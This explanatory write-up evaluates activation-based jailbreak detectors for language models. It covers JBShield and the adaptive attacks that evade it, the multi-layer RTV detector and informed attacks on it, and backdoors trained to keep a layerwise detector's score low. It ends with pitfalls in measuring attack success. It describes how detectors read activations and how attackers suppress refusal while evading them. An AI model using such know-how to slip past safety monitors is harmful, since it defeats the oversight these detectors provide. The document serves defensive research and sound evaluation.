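The JBShield detector shows how an informed attack can change the conclusion about a site. It checks the activations for two concepts, "toxic" and "jailbreak". It reads each concept at a single layer, at the last token of the prompt, and flags the prompt only if both are strong. *JBShield* (2025) reports a 0% success rate for some attacks, including attacks modified to evade the detector.

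In *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), Derya and Sunar found that an attacker who knew the detector succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against Llama-3-8B. This average leaves out prompts for which the search found no candidate attack. Counting those prompts as failures lowers the average to 43%.

They then built a replacement that reads three layers, called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It works as follows:

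1. At layers 18, 25 and 32, and at each of the prompt's last five tokens, RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activation and that layer's refusal direction. The resulting 15 numbers are the prompt's fingerprint.
2. In advance, the developer computes the average fingerprint of 100 harmless prompts and of 100 harmful ones, and how the numbers in each group vary together.
3. RTV measures how far a new prompt's fingerprint lies from each average and keeps the smaller distance.
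4. It flags the prompt if this distance exceeds a threshold that about 5% of ordinary prompts exceed.

Ordinary harmful requests pass this check, because the model should refuse them itself. RTV looks for prompts that resemble neither group. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f is the fingerprint, μ is the group's average and Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose two layers' readings have a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average at both layers has a distance of about 1.0. If it is one above at the first layer and one below at the second, the distance is about 4.5. Each reading is unremarkable by itself, but the combination is rare.

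RTV caught all 164 test prompts from the attack on JBShield. With a stricter threshold, which only 1% of ordinary prompts exceed, it caught 81%. Derya and Sunar next attacked RTV with full knowledge of its layers, averages and threshold. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7% of prompts and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

### What the extra layers contribute

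Derya and Sunar explain the result by a conflict between the attacker's two aims. The attacker has to suppress refusal to get an answer, but also has to make all 15 readings match those of an ordinary harmless prompt to escape detection. The attacks stopped the model refusing on about 95% of prompts but rarely made all the readings match. Later layers seem to be part of the reason. Prompts from the attack on JBShield lay between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18, but the model's processing had moved them towards the harmful group by layer 32.

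Their account of layer 18 itself is less convincing. They define the refusal direction as the harmful average minus the harmless one, so harmful prompts should score higher along it, but in their measurements harmless prompts score positive and harmful ones negative. If the direction they used was reversed, suppressing refusal and looking harmless would shift layer 18's activations the same way, and any conflict between the two goals would have to come from the later layers and the other tokens.

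The study also doesn't isolate the effect of reading more layers. RTV differs from JBShield in its tokens, signals and decision rule as well, and Derya and Sunar didn't run an informed attack on a one-layer version of RTV. Against the older attack, layer 18 alone did nearly as well as all three layers.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a detector that reads one layer with a version that reads every layer. The attacker trained a backdoor into the model while trying to keep the detector's score low. When the detector read one layer, the backdoor still worked 35.0% to 98.5% of the time. Moderate pressure to lower the score gained the attacker nothing when the detector read every layer. With more pressure, one of three backdoors worked 15.5% of the time and the others 2.0% or less.

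Checking more layers still doesn't guarantee robustness, because they all read the same residual stream and a single change can make several of them look normal at once. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which attackers evaded detectors that applied the same distance measure to thousands of raw activations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* similarly treats the value of combined safeguards as dependent on what they have in common. An extra layer helps when having to make it look normal makes the attacker's main goal harder to reach.

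The 7% figure should be treated with caution because Derya and Sunar were testing their own defence, on one model. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%. The search was limited to 600 steps and used 514.5 on average, so most attempts ran out of steps. That average is thirteen times the roughly 40 steps the attack on JBShield took, but it is close to the 500 steps of a default GCG run. The best value of the new attack's main setting was at the edge of the range they tried, so a value outside that range might have worked better.

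RTV was also worse than JBShield at detecting some standard jailbreaks. It caught 58% of PAIR's fluent, rewritten prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield, and 72% of AutoDAN's, compared with 97%. Nobody has yet reported an attack on RTV's input embeddings.

### Signs of a misleading result

**Failed optimisation.** A low success rate can mean that the attack didn't work properly. The clearest sign is that it also fails on the undefended model. Another is that success is still rising when the search reaches its limit. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found that mishandling one invisible whitespace token reduced GCG's success against Llama-2-7B by 28%. Some defences, such as RMU, make gradients less useful for guiding an attack, so tests should include attacks that don't use gradients.

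A strong attack on a model's activations can make its output incoherent, and a judge that checks for harmful content may then score that output as safe and credit the defence. A weaker version of the same attack might have produced a fluent, harmful answer. Evaluators should therefore count incoherent replies separately and try several attack strengths.

Automated judges also mark harmless replies as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies that a judge had marked as harmful as actually harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of replies could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

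Judge errors can distort a comparison between sites. An edit at one layer may produce apologies and an edit at another may produce gibberish, and the judge may misgrade them in different ways. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

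Testing one sample per prompt underestimates how often an attack succeeds. Drawing more samples fixes this but gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, 20 safe replies to a prompt have an 18% chance of producing at least one false success. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the measured success rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful, so a measured rate of 40% becomes 20% if people confirm half the flagged replies. This correction misses harmful replies that the judge marked safe, so the hand-checked sample should also include some replies marked safe.
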